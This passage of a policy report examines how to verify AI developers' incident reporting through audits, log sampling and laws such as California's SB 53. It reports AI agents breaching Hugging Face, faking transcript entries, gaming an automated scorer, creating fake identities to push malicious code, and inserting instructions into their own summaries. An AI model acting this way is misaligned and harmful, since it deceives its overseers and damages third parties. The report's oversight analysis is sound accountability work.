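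| **Points to a developer** | Sometimes | Usually, if the chat survives | Seldom | No | Seldom |
| **Shared definition** | Feasible | Difficult | Feasible | Feasible for auditors | Difficult |
| **Itemised reports** | Some | Few | Some | Some | Few |
| **Exposure known** | To the developer | To the developer | Only in part | To the developer | To the developer |
| **Best check** | Match reports to outside records | Match the most severe cases | Trace police cases back to the developer | Auditors sample the logs | Auditors sample the logs |

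The check works best for intrusions, because victims have their own reasons to keep logs and largely agree with developers on what counts as a break-in. The main weakness is that victims may not be able to attribute an intrusion, since an agent may leave nothing that identifies its developer.

Harm to users is easier to attribute, since people generally know which chatbot they were talking to, but it is difficult to define. A family may find a conversation on a dead relative's phone and disagree with the developer about whether the chatbot contributed to the death. Researchers could start with deaths in which a court or coroner examined the conversation, then look for them in the developer's reports. This would be a reverse record check limited to the most severe cases.

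In criminal misuse, the victim and the developer each see only part of the event. A fraud victim has the email but can't tell which model wrote it. The developer can see that an account asked for hundreds of such emails, but not whether anyone lost money. Police who seize a suspect's computer may find evidence of both the model's use and the fraud. An auditor could take a sample of those cases to the developer and check whether it had flagged the accounts.

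Incidents confined to training or testing leave no outside trace, and most near misses leave nothing that an outsider would recognise. In the UK institute's tests, an agent created fake identities to try to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Without the institute's report, the request might have looked like another stranger's suspicious contribution.

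### Two investigators, 18 sites and 23

Even for incidents that leave public traces, outside lists are incomplete. When outsiders searched for other sites that OpenAI's agents had used, one researcher listed 18 and one group listed 23. If 12 sites are on both lists, the two-list formula gives 18 × 23 / 12, or about 35 sites in all. If 16 are on both, it gives about 26.

Both overlaps are hypothetical. The last column shows the total if the lists are dependent with an odds ratio of 2.

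| Assumed overlap | Sites on at least one list | Total if the lists are independent | Total if the odds ratio is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 29 | 35 | 40 |
| 16 | 25 | 26 | 27 |

The investigators' shared search methods could have increased the overlap between the lists, which would make the lists look more complete than they are. Both lists would probably miss a site where the agents had left different text, so both estimates are probably too low. False entries would push the estimates up.

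A list that OpenAI compiled from its agents' logs would be a better comparison, because it would not depend on what a search engine could find. OpenAI would have to compile it before seeing the investigators' lists. If OpenAI's list contained 20 of the 29 sites in the first row, the match rate would be 69 percent.

### What OpenAI let outside investigators see

When an incident never leaves a developer's systems, outsiders can inspect those systems in place of an outside record, much as outside doctors reviewed hospital charts. In July and August 2026, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the Hugging Face breach on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation.

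| What the investigators had | What they did not have |
|---|---|
| Six days on site, over three visits | Direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning | The ability to run the main model involved |
| More than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board | A mandate to examine events before 26 June or after 13 July |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | A mandate to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation |
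| About $400,000 of free computing credits for the analysis | The final say over publishing non-public information |

The investigators' access improved as the work went on. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way help reconstruct an attack but are a poor basis for estimating what share of agents took part. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators say the later visits led them to expand and revise their report significantly.

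They also tested whether the transcripts were complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Even if they had traced all 100 messages, up to about 3 percent of the activity could have come from agents missing from the transcripts. The test also didn't cover the other channels the agents had used.

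An AI agent can tamper with the record of its own behaviour, which is a problem hospital inspectors do not face. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, contained faked commands or results. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They also had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes.

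Wijk and colleagues also knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledge that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of entry would not face this pressure, because it would not need an invitation.

Their investigation began with a single incident that was already public, so it could not measure a reporting rate, no matter how good the access was. Its scope did not include whether the breach was part of a wider pattern.

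### Sampling the logs

Auditors could estimate a reporting rate by drawing a random sample from all of a developer's runs. Because incidents are rare, they should sample more heavily from the runs that the developer's monitoring system has flagged.

Suppose a developer carries out a million runs in a quarter, and its system flags 2,000. Auditors read 500 of the flagged runs and find an incident in 100 of them, which implies about 400 among all the flagged runs. They also read 5,000 unflagged runs and find three incidents, which implies about 600 among all the unflagged runs. The estimated total is 1,000, of which the system caught 40 percent. If the developer reported 100 incidents that quarter, its reporting rate was about 10 percent.

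Most of the uncertainty comes from the auditors finding only three incidents in the 5,000 unflagged runs they checked. The 95 percent interval for incidents the system missed is about 120 to 1,750, so the reporting rate could be from 5 to 19 percent. If the auditors had found none, the system could still have missed up to about 600.

The auditors would need a complete list of runs to draw from and logs that neither the agents nor the developer could alter. Reading the sample would also be expensive, since many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word). But the sample would also capture near misses, such as attempted break-ins that a firewall stopped, if the auditors' definition included them.

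### What California requires developers to report

Incident-reporting laws could make developers' counts easier to check if they required detailed reports under a common definition. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

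- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
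- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, does not report which part of the definition he thought the breach failed to meet. The breach killed or injured nobody, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could have applied.

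Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, considered whether the breach met each part of that clause. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen information, but in July nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The faked transcripts that METR's team later found strengthen the case for deception. However, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling an automated scorer rather than people, and whether that counts as subverting a developer's monitoring is debatable.

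Commentators also disagree about the exclusion for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion as covering only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself, which fits the text better. On that reading, OpenAI's evaluation isn't excluded, because it was designed to test hacking.

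They think the last requirement, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. A data theft that injures no one falls far short of 50 casualties, even if it shows what the models can do.

The most thoroughly documented AI incident of the year may therefore never appear in California's count. Comparing that count with outsiders' records would test whether the state's definition covers what outsiders call an incident, not whether OpenAI reports honestly.

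### A public total without names

The reports would be detailed enough to match with independent records. Each must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. But the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report containing only "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed.

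A total can expose an undercount only when outside investigators know of more qualifying incidents than were reported. If the state's report gives four incidents and investigators know of five from the same period that clearly met the definition, the report omitted at least one. If they know of only three, they can't tell from the total whether any were omitted, because the four could include all three or none of them.

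The office may also have to remove a lot of detail to keep companies anonymous. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that in late January 2026, xAI and OpenAI were the only developers publicly known to be covered by the law. More have probably come under it since, but with so few companies, even the month of an incident could identify the company involved.

The state could do the matching itself. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, both developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially through the same portal, so the office can collect both lists. It could state, for example, that it had confirmed 12 incidents reported by the public and that developers had also reported seven of them. That would give a match rate without naming any company. Staff would first have to exclude public reports based on a developer's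 own announcement. The law requires the office to review developers' reports but not the public's.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one has, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Members of the public can report suspected incidents in New York too. But New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so New York will receive reports sooner, but only about the same narrow set of incidents.

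A short deadline also does little to reveal incidents that a developer has not noticed. If the deadline is counted from when the developer learns of an incident, a developer that searches its logs less often will have fewer incidents to report.

Fines are small relative to a large developer's revenue. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to report an incident, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. New York can fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations.

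Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to *United States*, Tam's summary of the new state laws. These audits will check compliance, so an auditor could confirm that a company had reported every critical safety incident it identified without looking for incidents it had missed. The audits will produce a reporting rate only if auditors can sample the raw logs and define incidents broadly enough for the sample to contain some. Tam also notes that bills in Congress would require incident reporting and independent audits nationally, but none has become law.

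OpenAI notified European authorities of the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, although the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable under the EU's AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks developers to monitor outside sources for incidents involving their models. This should help them find incidents they would otherwise miss, but it makes their reports harder to check. A developer that reports every incident it finds in the newspapers will have a perfect match rate against the press, however many other incidents it leaves out. Each report should therefore state how the developer first learned of the incident. Researchers could then calculate the match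 rate using only incidents the developer found itself.

### Narrow thresholds and confidential reports

There are good reasons not to make developers report everything. A rule that covered every unexpected action by an agent would bring in many trivial reports, and officials might overlook the serious ones. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

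Confidentiality has practical benefits too. A public report could reveal a weakness that other attackers might use, or identify a victim who would rather stay anonymous. Developers would have less reason to look for incidents if every report could lead to a lawsuit or a headline. Arnold and Llerena want much broader reporting but still recommend confidentiality, and would let companies anonymise and aggregate some reports so that the law does not punish them for uncovering problems.

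Arnold and Llerena object that the present threshold defeats the purpose of reporting. Governments don't need a report to learn that an AI system has killed 50 people. Reports under the deception clause could give them new information, but a developer may need a long investigation to establish whether a model deceived it or increased the risk of a catastrophe. The law therefore makes reporting depend on facts that the report is supposed to help establish. Arnold and Llerena would require brief reports on a wide range of unexpected or worrying events, and keep the narrow definition for more burdensome disclosures.

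Critics also complain that the law's transparency measures stop short of full public visibility (CalMatters, 2025). GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, victims and the companies themselves, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

The case for a broader definition of an incident seems stronger than the case for publishing every report. A high reporting threshold leaves almost nothing to match, whereas confidentiality only limits who can do the matching. A regulator or auditor with access to both lists can publish a match rate without revealing the details. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in the California law, under which companies are trusted to manage risks and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. It also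 says that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose confidential information. This would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face breach, but not thousands of posts on a public wiki. In the quoted passage, OpenAI asks for monitoring but not for reporting what the monitoring finds.

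### OpenAI's voluntary reports

Voluntary reports describe individual incidents, so for now they are likely to be more useful for matching than California's summaries. OpenAI published six incident reports with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Future reports are supposed to describe what happened, any harm, and how the company discovered the problem.

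Knowing when an incident occurred, was discovered and was published lets a checker separate slow detection from slow disclosure, which wasn't possible with the 84-day delay in the Medicare case. In one of the six incidents, a model uploaded a file to the internet so it could cite it as a source. OpenAI discovered this on 25 May 2026, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates what appears to be the same incident to October 2025. If both articles describe the same incident, OpenAI took roughly seven months to discover it and another 114 days to publish it.

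The number of reports differs from the number of incidents because one of the six reports covers 27 cases in which a model inserted instructions into its own summaries. Any OpenAI employee can flag an incident, but the company's own staff decide whether to publish it. If an incident is missing from the reports, OpenAI may not have noticed it or may have chosen not to disclose it.

Publication delays can also affect the check. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but has set no deadline for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases include those that affect third parties, and the Hugging Face breach would have been one, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI may therefore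 take longest to publish the incidents that outsiders are best placed to check. A researcher could calculate the match rate 90 days after each incident and again after a year, to avoid counting late reports as missing.
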